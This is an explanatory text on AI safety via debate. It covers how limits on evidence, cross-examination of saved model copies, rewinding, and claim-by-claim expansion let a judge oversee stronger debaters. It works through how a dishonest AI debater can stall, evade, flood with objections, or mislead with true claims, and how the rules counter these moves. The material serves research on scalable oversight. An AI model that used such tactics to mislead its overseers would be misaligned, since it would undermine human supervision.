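Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its bolts are sound, and each debater can reveal three facts. All four bolts are sound. One debater says that the bridge is safe and shows three of them. The other says that it is unsafe and reveals only facts about the paint, which are irrelevant to safety. The judge then has to rely on how likely the fourth bolt was to be sound before the debate. If that chance was 50%, the judge ends up 50% sure that the bridge is safe. If only one bolt in a hundred is sound, the judge ends up 99% sure that the bridge is unsafe, even though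 it is safe.

If one bolt had been faulty, the other debater could have shown it in a single turn. A tight limit therefore favors a debater who has to show that something is wrong over one who has to show that everything is in order, for example that a program contains no hidden back door.

This example depends heavily on the judge, though. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the revealed facts as if they were chosen at random. A judge who reasoned like Irving and colleagues' amateur watching a game of Go would ask why the second debater talked about paint when a single bad bolt would have won, and would naturally conclude that there was no bad bolt. With that judge, the honest debater could win without showing any bolts.

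Other questions are difficult even for a judge who considers what the debaters left out. Suppose a lamp has four switches, and flipping any one of them turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge stays at 50% on whether the lamp is on until they have seen all four. When the debaters have shown only three, the judge can't infer anything about the lamp from the missing fourth.

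Suppose there are more switches and the judge expects nearly all of them to be down. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is up, the judge goes from almost sure that the lamp is off to almost sure that it is on, or the reverse, so whoever speaks last wins. The same thing happened in the vacation debate, where the passport problem reversed the verdict and the expedited passport reversed it again.

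A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one fact reveals an unlikely problem and another reveals an equally unlikely solution. Until someone mentions the problem, the two possibilities cancel out. Once the dishonest debater reveals it, the judge's estimate drops to zero and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution. In a harder version, one problem takes several turns to answer. If the honest case needs *K* facts, and the opponent raises *d* problems that each take *k* turns to answer, the honest debater needs *K* + *d* × *k* turns. With three facts and four problems that take four turns each, the total is 19 turns.

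Designers can test for some of these failures by running the same debate again with the speaking order reversed. Suppose the judge's final estimate is 0.3 when one debater speaks last and 0.8 when the other does. Both estimates result from optimal play, and at least one must be off by 0.25 or more, half the gap between them. But a small gap doesn't show that a debate is working, because the judge can reach the same wrong estimate in either order, as in the bridge example.

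Short debates work better when the evidence comes in independent pieces. Each piece then adds to or subtracts from the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer, and good debaters show their strongest pieces first. The judge's error depends on the difference between the two sides' unshown evidence, so cutting the debate short does little harm if the two are about equal.

A tight limit on claims favours the side with the strongest few pieces of evidence, which may not be the side with the most evidence overall. Suppose the wrong side has three pieces of evidence worth 3.5 in total, measured in natural log-odds, and the right side has twenty worth 0.3 each, or 6 in total. A judge who starts at 50% and sees everything should be 92% confident in the right answer. If each side can show only three pieces, the judge sees 3.5 against 0.9 and gives the right answer a 7% chance.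 The right side doesn't have the stronger visible case until the limit reaches twelve pieces.

Kovařík and Carey also prove a reassuring result for questions in which a few facts matter much more than the rest. If each fact matters at most half as much as the one before it, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a fact, the error after *N* turns each is at most

*L* ÷ 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

where *L* limits how much the answer can vary overall and the brackets mean rounding down. Nine turns bring the error to at most an eighth of *L*, and 25 turns to at most a thirty-second. The truth can come out roughly right here long before the debaters have shown everything.

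Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model can only reveal individual facts. They can't say "this patch is the dog's ear" and be held to it. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims, and the commitments they create, are critical to making debate work. A debater who commits to a detailed story can lose on a single fact that doesn't fit it.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination can get those commitments without making the judge read them. Each time a debater writes something, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything written since.

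Under the 2019 rules, a debater may use a cross-examination in place of an argument. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so the debaters may produce up to about 2,200 characters, of which the judge reads at most 400.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or to the ice alone. A debater who had followed the whole debate would choose whichever answer helped at that point, but the saved copy can't, because it has no information about which half of its argument is under attack.

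If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that displacement increases but disputes that the water spills over, because more ice under water doesn't mean more water pushed aside in total. If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, because the air has escaped and no longer displaces any water. Either way, the honest debater can hold the opponent to the copy's answer by quoting it.

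The dishonest debater could instead give different answers at different times, but then the honest debater can show the contradiction. Suppose the copy answers "only the ice" 70% of the time and "ice and air" the other 30%. Asking ten times gives about a 97% chance of getting both answers.

Cross-examination also helps when the debaters can reveal only a few facts. Suppose the lamp is off and the dishonest debater says it is on. The honest debater can ask a saved copy of the dishonest debater for the position of every switch. If the copy gives the true positions, they contradict the claim that the lamp is on. If it gives positions that fit the claim, at least one is false, and the honest debater needs to reveal only that switch.

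The same idea works for a calculation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any intermediate state. If the copy usually gives the same answer for each bit, it has in effect committed to the whole calculation, even though nobody has written it down. The honest debater can then narrow the dispute to one false step that involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to make the step look right, repeated questions to the early copy will expose the change.

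*Writeup* reports a proof that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. The proof assumes that the debaters can handle solutions that long, which real debaters can't. It also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, which may not be true of real debaters.

Cross-examination was also hard to test on people, because nobody can save a copy of a human debater. The OpenAI researchers used substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could go back to the point where the opponent first used the term and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. Barnes and Christiano also describe a team version, in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.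 That gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they meant. The researchers found cross-examination promising in several physics examples, but those examples don't show that it makes honest debaters win.

A dishonest debater can still try to evade questions. When asked whether a claim is true, the copy might answer that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can rephrase the question, and can quote the evasion if the opponent later relies on the claim. The researchers hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the honest debater. They also worried that cross-examination would give dishonest debaters new ways to cause confusion and force a draw.

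Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater wants its answers to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with those of its own saved copies. These aims conflict if both debaters are copies of the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. Teammates have no secret way to coordinate, so the other team can predict anything they can predict about each other. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would stick with.

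Choosing the best of ten answers can hurt honest debaters too. If an honest model gives a careless answer 5% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. The judge then sees only the careless answer.

Cross-examination settles what a debater meant, but it doesn't shorten the explanation a judge needs to see why the answer is right, and it can't expose an error that neither debater can find.

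### Rewinding a model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of checking answers that relies on restoring a model to an earlier state, which can't be done with a person. A verifier questions one AI, the prover, and can restore it to an earlier point before each question. The prover's answer then can't depend on questions the verifier had already asked since that point.

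The prover works out its written proof in stages, and later stages can depend on what the verifier has already sent. Guan and colleagues prove that a prover under rewinding can do no better than one that fixes each stage before the verifier asks about it. This formalizes the hope behind cross-examination, that questioning an earlier copy forces a debater to commit to the details before the questions come. An honest prover doesn't have to write out the whole proof, because it can work out each part when the verifier asks for it.

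Guan and colleagues' method also works without the honest opponent that debate needs, but it requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of its individual judgements are wrong. To defend a false result, a prover has to falsify more than that share, so a random sample will probably include a false judgement. If 30% of the judgements are false, ten random checks miss all of them less than 3% of the time.

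The saved state has to include the model's source of randomness, so that the same question always gets the same answer. An opponent could then no longer repeat a question until a careless answer turned up, though rewording the question might still work. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as an outside file.

Their first experiment uses the digit images from the 2018 pixel game. A classifier guesses the digit from many random selections of six pixels from one image, and the claim being tested is that most of the guesses favour a particular digit. With about 67 million selections, the verifier typically had to check 80. But Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many selections as it checked. They also leave out the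 work of saving and restoring the model, although each restore of a real model means copying its state.

Long explanations often lack the robustness the method requires. In a chain of reasoning where one false judgement changes the conclusion, the guaranteed number of checks rises to roughly the number of judgements in the chain. The method also starts from a computation with exactly defined steps. To use it on the iceberg argument, someone would first have to turn the English into such a computation, which means deciding what "displacement" refers to.

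## Keeping the text short by expanding one claim at a time

A designer can limit how much the judge reads without limiting how large an argument may be. The debaters write out only the part of the argument they disagree about, then only the disputed part of that, until they reach a step the judge can check. An honest explanation with a thousand steps takes a few more rounds than one with ten, but no round gets longer.

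### Why free text failed

The OpenAI researchers first tried a looser format, in which the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, or about 56 words. They planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with how often people were right before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right answer or the wrong one. But the workers rushed, and the format still didn't work with more careful judges who could talk to the debaters.

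According to *Writeup*, the honest debater couldn't focus the debate on the flaw in the opponent's case. The dishonest debater dodged questions, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Often the debaters just repeated their most persuasive point in slightly different words. These problems probably mattered more than lack of space, since each turn had more room than an argument gets under the later rules. In theory a debate narrows to a particular disagreement, but a free-text format doesn't force debaters to do this.

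### The 2019 rules

The rules that followed give each round a single subject. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. A round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four claims. The argument, including the position it supports, must fit in 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can make any number of objections within a total of 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
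3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit falls by one. (The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which, to make the test harder.)
5. When the depth limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

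The judge must decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than on its own. All the rounds appear in one document, but the judge should focus on the last one and use the others for context.

Conceding lets a debater correct a minor mistake. If the honest debater gets an unimportant date wrong, they can accept the correction, which then becomes part of their argument, and nothing else changes. Challenging is riskier because the whole debate may then depend on that one objection.

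These rules also make flooding easier to answer. In the earlier example, a claim took 15 words and a refutation took 60, so three-quarters of the claims went unanswered. Here, challenging an objection takes no words. If a debater fits ten bad objections into 250 characters, each gets 25 characters, and the honest debater can challenge all ten. Only one goes forward, and the honest debater then has another 250 characters to answer it.

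If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume under the rules that each objection would probably have succeeded. *Writeup* questions this assumption. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and makes an objection that has a 20% chance of success. If the honest debater challenges it, the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 80%. If conceding would leave them with an 88% chance, they should concede, even though the objection would probably have failed.

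### Counting the primes up to 20

*Writeup* illustrates the rules with the question of how many primes there are up to 20, which anyone can check. The honest debater correctly says eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), and the dishonest debater says nine.

To defend nine, the dishonest debater can split the range and say there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects only to the first, saying there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, which becomes the subject of the next round.

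The dishonest debater now splits the smaller range, claiming three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks in cross-examination whether "between" includes 5. The answer is that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime. The judge looks at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, sees that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater.

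If the dishonest debater had included 5 in the upper range, that range really would have contained two primes, 5 and 7. But the lower range also includes 5, so adding the two counts would have counted it twice and given the wrong number of primes up to 10. The honest debater would then have objected to adding the counts. A wrong total must come from either a wrong count or a wrong way of combining the counts, and the honest debater can object to either.

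### How much reading this saves

Suppose every argument has four claims and the debate runs for ten rounds. If one side wrote out its whole argument, the last round alone would have 4¹⁰ claims, or about a million. The full text would contain about 350,000 arguments of 250 characters each, or 14 million words. A judge reading 200 words a minute would need more than a thousand hours to read it.

In the debate, the judge reads only one path through all this. Each round has two arguments and two sets of objections, totaling at most 1,000 characters. Ten rounds therefore take at most 10,000 characters, or about 1,600 words. The same judge can read that in eight minutes, which is within the ten minutes the OpenAI researchers allowed. A judge who can decide from the last round alone needs less than a minute.

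This requires debaters to write very short claims. When an argument consists of a position and four supporting claims, each statement gets 50 characters. "Radioactive decay rates do not change over time" takes up 47 of them, which leaves no room to say why. With two claims per argument, each statement gets about 83 characters, but the argument branches more slowly, so reaching a million end points takes 20 rounds and the judge's reading time doubles to sixteen minutes.

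### Searching by halves

The same kind of search works on any calculation with exact steps. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the result of doubling 1 eight times. The answer is 256, but Alice says 320. In each round, she must give the value at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Round | What Alice is defending | Her midpoint | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
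| 1 | 1 becomes 320 in eight doublings | 16 after four | 16 becomes 320 in four |
| 2 | 16 becomes 320 in four doublings | 80 after two | 16 becomes 80 in two |
| 3 | 16 becomes 80 in two doublings | 40 after one | 16 becomes 40 in one |

The judge doubles 16, gets 32 and rules against Alice. No other midpoint would have made both halves true, because two true halves would give 256.

This search shows why debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, as Irving and colleagues proved. The "reasonable amount of memory" in the definition of PSPACE is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Even so, the calculation can be astronomically long. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and could pass through most of them before it stops. (It can't run for longer than that and still finish, because returning to an earlier state would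 put it in a loop.)

Nobody could read 10³⁰ steps, but a person can read one 100-bit state. Alice describes the state at the midpoint, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this on that half until they reach a single step after 100 rounds. The judge has then read about 100 descriptions of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits. The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of steps. That logarithm is never much more than the number of bits of memory, so the debate is a reasonable length if the memory is a reasonable size.

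### When the debaters have limited computing power

Bob's job in that debate is impossible in practice, because to say which half of a 10³⁰-step calculation is wrong, he has to know what the state at the midpoint should be. The 2018 result avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest side. An honest Alice has to run a calculation of *T* steps only once. An honest Bob checks both halves of the disputed stretch in each round, which takes *T* steps in the first round, *T*/2 in the second, *T*/4 in the third and so on, or less than 2*T* in total. For a calculation of a million steps, he runs fewer than two million, and the judge checks about 20 states and one step. The honest side still wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing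 power. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debaters do a manageable amount of work and the judge does much less.

Some steps can depend on human judgement, such as whether a sentence in a contract means what the client wanted. The debaters predict how a person would answer, and the judge asks a person only about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that every passage matters, because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, but that paying experts to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. With their method, the number of sentences a person has to read doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

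This is also an argument for having two debaters. Computer scientists knew how a weak checker could verify a calculation by questioning one powerful but untrusted prover. Those general results don't hold when some steps depend on a source that the checker can consult but can't look inside, such as a person's judgement. With two provers arguing against each other, the checker can verify the calculation again.

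People often disagree, so the paper also has a version in which Alice gives probabilities. In the caffeine review, for example, she might say that a person would have a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, many people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can still be large. It grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to small changes in individual judgements. A sensitivity of 1 means that the probability of the final answer moves no more than the largest shift in any individual judgement. At that sensitivity, the paper's formula requires about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, because the formula's constants were chosen to make the proof work,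 and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

The method also doesn't help when the human-readable argument is too long for the debaters to write.

### Counting the bits a judge must check

The bound on debate query complexity in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, log₂ *s* + 3 for a circuit of *s* gates, grows very slowly. A circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, or about 1.1 trillion, requires

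log₂(2⁴⁰) + 3 = 43 bits.

Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit. But Alice's list of gate outputs is about 137 gigabytes, and Bob has to find the faulty gate in it. The paper leaves open whether the judge's work would stay this small if the debaters weren't all-powerful.

The paper also analyses a debate that moves down through the circuit one gate at a time. Suppose the last gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and Alice says it outputs 0. She then has to point to an input she says is 0. If that input comes from a gate that outputs 1 when either of its inputs is 1, Bob has to point to one he says is 1. They continue until they reach part of the original question, which the judge can look up. This takes at most one more check than the circuit has levels. For a circuit with a million gates in a thousand levels, that could be 1,001 checks, compared with 23 if Alice writes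 out every value and Bob points to an error.

The OpenAI rules are closer to the one-gate-at-a-time debate. They suit an argument that branches widely, where a million end points can lie only ten levels down. A chain of a thousand steps could take a thousand rounds if the debaters go back one step at a time. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half reduces this to ten rounds, but then Alice has to describe in a few dozen characters everything the argument has established by step 500. This is easy if the result at the midpoint is just the number 16, but much harder if the argument is about whether a computer program is safe.

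Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that no method can use many fewer checks than the logarithm of the number of bits the answer could depend on. A judge who makes 20 checks, choosing each one according to the answers so far, can reach only about a million different places. If the answer could depend on any one of a million bits, the judge therefore needs about 20 checks. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three checks.

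Their main theorem extends the logarithmic bound to PSPACE. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the calculation a judge would use to decide who won, and Bob points to an error in it. The real judge only has to read the part of the calculation that Bob disputes, not the debate itself.

But if the judge checks only one step, the outcome depends on the judge getting that step right. Suppose an argument has a million end points and the judge would misjudge one in a thousand. A dishonest debater could then try to put the error in any of about a thousand places. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the open problem of whether debate could still work if human judgements were wrong on some set of questions.

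### What a claim loses on its own

A claim in English may mean little without the argument it came from, whereas a judge who checks one gate of a circuit already knows what the gate does. The 2019 rules let the judge read the earlier rounds for context, but after ten rounds that means reading 10,000 characters instead of 1,000. Even then the judge may not have enough context, as the dispute over "the iceberg's displacement" showed.

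Separating claims can also hide the relationship between them. Suppose the dishonest debater's case requires a suspect to have been in London at noon and in Paris half an hour later. The honest debater knows that the claims can't both be true, but not which one is false, and so gives each a 50% chance. A judge who looks at the claims separately and treats them as independent would put the chance that both are true at 25%, when it is actually zero.

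Barnes and Christiano fix this by changing what the debaters assume. When both debaters answer one of a side's questions, they assume that side's answers to its earlier questions are correct. The honest debater gives the London claim a 50% chance and then, assuming the suspect was in London at noon, gives the Paris claim no chance. The debaters now clearly disagree about the Paris claim, and the judge can see why.

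Uncertain claims cause another problem when the last round decides the whole debate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time by overstating their confidence.

Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. When the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one. When it turns out to be false, they lose about 5.3. On average, exaggerating costs them

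0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09 points.

Training then has to reward the highest average score and not the most wins.

Some claims aren't clearly true or false even with their context. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Under their later rules, the judge chooses the better of two answers to a question, and so can prefer "France has no king" without deciding whether the original sentence is false.

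A case built on many weak pieces of evidence is harder to narrow down, because no single piece settles it. If the debaters can put a number on each piece, they can split the total as they split the count of primes. For example, a debater with twenty pieces worth 0.3 each could make four claims, each that a group of five is worth 1.5. An opponent who thinks the total is too high can then dispute one group, and then one piece in that group. But the pieces have to be independent, or their values can't simply be added. The debater also has to persuade the judge that a piece is worth 0.3 and not 0.1, which may be much harder than checking whether 7 is prime.

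### True claims with a misleading implication

Expanding one claim at a time works best when a wrong answer rests on a false claim, but a dishonest debater can build a misleading argument entirely out of true claims.

Suppose a block of plain ice is floating in a tub, and the dishonest debater says that the water level will rise when it melts. They make three true claims: part of the ice is above the surface, that part will turn into water and run into the tub, and adding water to a tub raises the level. If the honest debater has to dispute one of these claims, they will lose the next round.

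The argument leaves out that ice shrinks when it melts. A litre of floating ice has about 917 millilitres below the surface and 83 above it, and it melts into 917 millilitres of water, so the level stays the same, as in the earlier ice-cube puzzle.

The 2019 rules already allow an objection to how an argument's claims fit together. Barnes and Christiano's later rules make this part of every argument by always including the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. They call a dispute over this question a "meta-debate". The honest debater can accept all three claims about the ice and dispute only whether they show that the level will rise.

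The next round is then about that dispute, and the honest debater gets another 250 characters to explain that the melting ice shrinks by as much as was sticking out of the water. A debater whose honest argument needs more room can therefore explain what the opponent left out without having to fit it into the first round or pretend that one of the opponent's claims is false.

The judge has more to do in this kind of round, because deciding whether three claims support a conclusion means considering them all together and thinking about what might be missing. A judge deciding whether 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10 can ignore the rest of the debate. The 250-character limit keeps the reading short, but a layperson may still find the argument about the ice convincing until someone mentions shrinkage. The honest debater therefore has to know what is missing and be able to say it briefly.

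A dishonest debater can use the same move against a sound argument, accepting every claim but denying that they support the answer. The honest debater then has to use a round to show that they do. If three of ten rounds are used for disputes like this, only seven are left for splitting claims. With four claims per argument, that reaches about 16,000 end points instead of a million. A designer can raise the depth limit to compensate, but each extra round gives the judge up to 1,000 more characters to read.

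## Who should choose the claim to expand

When debaters expand one claim at a time, the judge sees only one path through the argument, so the verdict may depend on who chooses the path. The debater who made the claims, the opponent or the judge could choose it, or the debaters could draw lots.

### Letting the opponent choose

In the debate about doubling 1 eight times, Bob was the right one to choose which half of Alice's calculation to examine, because he wanted to find her error and knew where it was. According to *Writeup*, debate works well only if the honest debater can steer the debate to the flaw and the verdict then depends on that small piece. A dishonest debater who expects this has to avoid any claim that looks false on close inspection, which makes a wrong answer much harder to defend.

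The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a very small debate that shows how much a choice like Bob's can be worth. Each of five facts is equally likely to favour either side, and the right decision is the one that at least three of them favour. Both debaters know all five, while the listener knows none and has time to see only one or two. The table shows in how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts the listener decides wrongly.

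| Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| Both debaters show one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater wins by showing two facts from the same group (1 to 3, or 4 and 5) | 4 |
| One debater shows a fact and the other replies with one | 3 |
| One debater lists three facts and the other tries to refute one | 0 |

Under the last rule, a debater with three favourable facts lists them, and the opponent can't refute any. A debater with fewer has to include at least one false claim, and the opponent picks that one. The listener looks at one fact at most and never decides wrongly. The other four rules only let debaters say what they prove on the spot, but this one lets a debater make three claims without proving any, because the opponent will choose which one to test.

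This listener never misreads a fact, though. Suppose an honest explanation has ten steps. The judge would rule correctly on nine of them 99% of the time, but on the tenth only 70% of the time, because following it requires several unfamiliar definitions. If the step were chosen at random, the honest debater would win 96% of the time. A dishonest opponent would choose the tenth step, and the honest debater would then win only 70% of the time.

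An honest critic still gains a lot from choosing which claim to expand. If one step in ten of a dishonest argument is false, a random draw will pick it 10% of the time, while a critic who knows the error can pick it every time. In this example, letting the critic choose helps honest critics far more than it hurts honest authors.

But honest authors face more risk as their explanations get longer, because a dishonest opponent needs only one step that is tedious or confusing enough for the judge to get wrong. If each step has a 2% chance of being one, an explanation with ten steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an explanation with a hundred steps has an 87% chance.

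### OpenAI's worst-case test

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, both sides raised objections, and the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one went forward, "in order to be conservative".

A dishonest debater who chooses which claim to expand can avoid every objection to their own false claim and pick one of their objections to the honest argument instead. The false claim may never come up again, and the honest debater has to win on whichever point of their own case is hardest to defend in 250 characters.

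The honest debater can remove an objection about a minor detail from the list by conceding it. But if the dishonest debater attacks a step that the conclusion depends on, conceding may lose the debate.

Letting the dishonest debater choose which claim to expand makes sense as a test. If honest debaters win more than 90% of the time when a skilled dishonest opponent chooses, they should do at least as well under any other rule for choosing, because no other rule could pick a worse claim for them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the honest debater might have won if allowed to choose the flawed part of the opponent's argument.

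Training can't use the same rule, because the designer doesn't know which debater is dishonest and wouldn't need a debate if they did.

### Drawing lots

A rule that looks fairer is to have each debater propose a claim and choose between the two at random. Barnes and Christiano found that the dishonest debater can then ask the same question again whenever they win the draw, so the debate may go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can check.

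Suppose the honest debater needs ten expansions to reach a checkable step, and the dishonest debater always goes back to the original question. The debate reaches that step only if the honest debater wins ten draws in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average. At up to 1,000 characters a round, that is about 27 hours of reading. A limit of ten rounds would give the judge much less to read, but the honest debater would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the checkable step.

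Looping does less damage if a repeated question only wastes the round and the debate continues from where it was. Reaching the bottom would then take 20 rounds on average instead of 10. The designer could also ban repeated questions, but then someone has to decide whether a reworded question is a repeat.

### Paying to choose

Barnes and Christiano's solution, which they call recursion payments, is to make a debater give up a small part of their score to choose what comes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would do this. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses. If both would, one is picked at random to choose.

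Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a debater can offer to give up 0.05 points to choose the claim to expand. If both debaters offer, a random draw decides who chooses, and only the winner of the draw gives up the points. The honest debater would win 60% of the time if the debate stopped now and 90% of the time after taking it to the flaw. Choosing is therefore worth 0.30 points to the honest debater, which is more than 0.05, so they make the offer.

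The dishonest debater can give up points to repeat an old question, but gains nothing by it. If the debate has no round limit, the honest debater will eventually win a draw, and the dishonest debater's chance of winning will then fall from 40% to 10%. Before then, the dishonest debater would win one draw on average and lose 0.05 points on the repeat.

With a round limit, stalling can be worthwhile. If one round is left and the dishonest debater offers to pay, they have an even chance of winning the draw and running out the clock. Their expected score is

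½ × 0.10 + ½ × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.225,

compared with 0.10 if they don't offer. The same calculation for earlier rounds gives the following scores.

| Rounds left | Dishonest debater doesn't pay | Dishonest debater offers to pay and stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.094 |

In this example, stalling is worthwhile only in the last two rounds. A larger point deduction would discourage it earlier, but no deduction solves the problem in the last round. The dishonest debater loses whatever the honest debater gains from choosing, so the last choice is worth 0.30 points to both, and a deduction large enough to deter one would deter the other.

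Charging debaters points for each choice can also limit the length of honest arguments. If the honest debater has to choose ten times to reach the flaw, at 0.05 points each, it loses 0.50 points to gain 0.30. It would do better to let the debate end early and accept a 60% chance of winning. Ten choices are worthwhile only if the charge is below 0.03 points per choice, and the lower the charge, the earlier stalling becomes worthwhile for the dishonest debater.

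Payments also don't stop a distraction that works. If a confusing question would raise the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 40% to 55%, it is worth 0.15 points, so the debater will give up 0.05 points to ask it. Payments filter out questions that are unlikely to change the verdict, whether or not those questions would help the judge find the truth.

This filter saves the judge some reading. For example, if the honest debater would win 97% of the time now and 99% of the time after another round, neither side has enough to gain from choosing a claim to expand, and the debate ends. A later method, prover-estimator debate, replaces the debaters' choice with probabilities for the claims.

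### Letting the author choose

The debater who makes an argument often knows best which part needs more room. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater could spend a round explaining what "displacement" means before anything else depended on it. A dishonest opponent would never ask for this, because the confusion helps their side.

A dishonest debater who could choose which claim to expand would choose a true one. In the debate about primes up to 20, the dishonest debater's count for 11 to 20 was right. If the debater expanded that count, the judge would find 11, 13, 17 and 19 and might then trust the total.

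A judge can allow for this by asking for stronger evidence when the author picked it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can verify only one thing. In one of their examples, a worker describes their performance in two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the previous bosses.

Suppose the worker scores between 0 and 1 in each job, all scores are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the worker says, always checks the first job, and hires if that score is at least ½ will be wrong a quarter of the time.

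If the worker chooses the job and the employer still hires at ½, the employer is also wrong a quarter of the time, because workers with one decent score and one terrible score get hired. Raising the threshold to ⅔ reduces the error rate to a sixth. The remaining errors come from three groups, each an eighteenth of all workers. The employer wrongly hires workers with a high score in the first job and a very low one in the second, wrongly hires those with the reverse, and wrongly turns down good workers with two middling scores. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule has a lower error rate in this example.

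Letting the author choose can therefore be useful, but the judge's caution hurts honest authors. A worker who scored 0.6 in both jobs deserves to be hired but has no score impressive enough to show. An honest debater with many modest pieces of evidence has the same problem.

People seem to draw conclusions from the evidence a speaker leaves out. In their 2001 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The students could reply with a favourable report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's, and 69% thought Wednesday's would be more persuasive, although the evidence in both was equally good. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

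But such inferences can mislead a judge. *Selected Facts*, a later theoretical paper on the same kind of problem, finds that a speaker won't always reveal the strongest fact in their favour, and concludes that the listener has to consider that the speaker may be understating their case.

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), Burdea, Montero and Sefton tested both ways of choosing on people. Senders knew two numbers from 1 to 9 and made claims about both. Receivers saw one of the two numbers and decided whether to accept. Receivers earned money for accepting when the total was at least 11 and for rejecting when it was lower, while senders always wanted them to accept. In one version the receiver chose which number to check, and in the other the sender chose which to reveal.

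When senders chose which number to reveal, they typically revealed the higher one and exaggerated the lower one. When receivers chose, they picked somewhat erratically and were less likely to see the higher number. Receivers earned less than they could have in theory in both versions. Their earnings didn't differ significantly between the two, so letting the interested party choose did little harm, at least in this simple game.

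A debate could give authors some of this choice without letting them decide which claim settles the debate. For example, each author could have one extra turn of 250 characters to explain any step, after which the opponent would choose the claim for the next round. A dishonest author could waste the extra turn on something true and irrelevant, but the opponent could still choose the claim that contains the flaw. The judge would have to read up to 500 more characters.

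### Letting the judge choose

A judge has no reason to steer the debate away from a flaw, but usually doesn't know where to look. In an experiment from April 2026, letting judges choose a few checks made some of them worse at judging.

Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, and each debater made three statements per debate. Both could read a page-long description of the continent, but the judge couldn't. The judge could instead pick assertions from the debate and ask another copy of the model whether the description supported them. That copy was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

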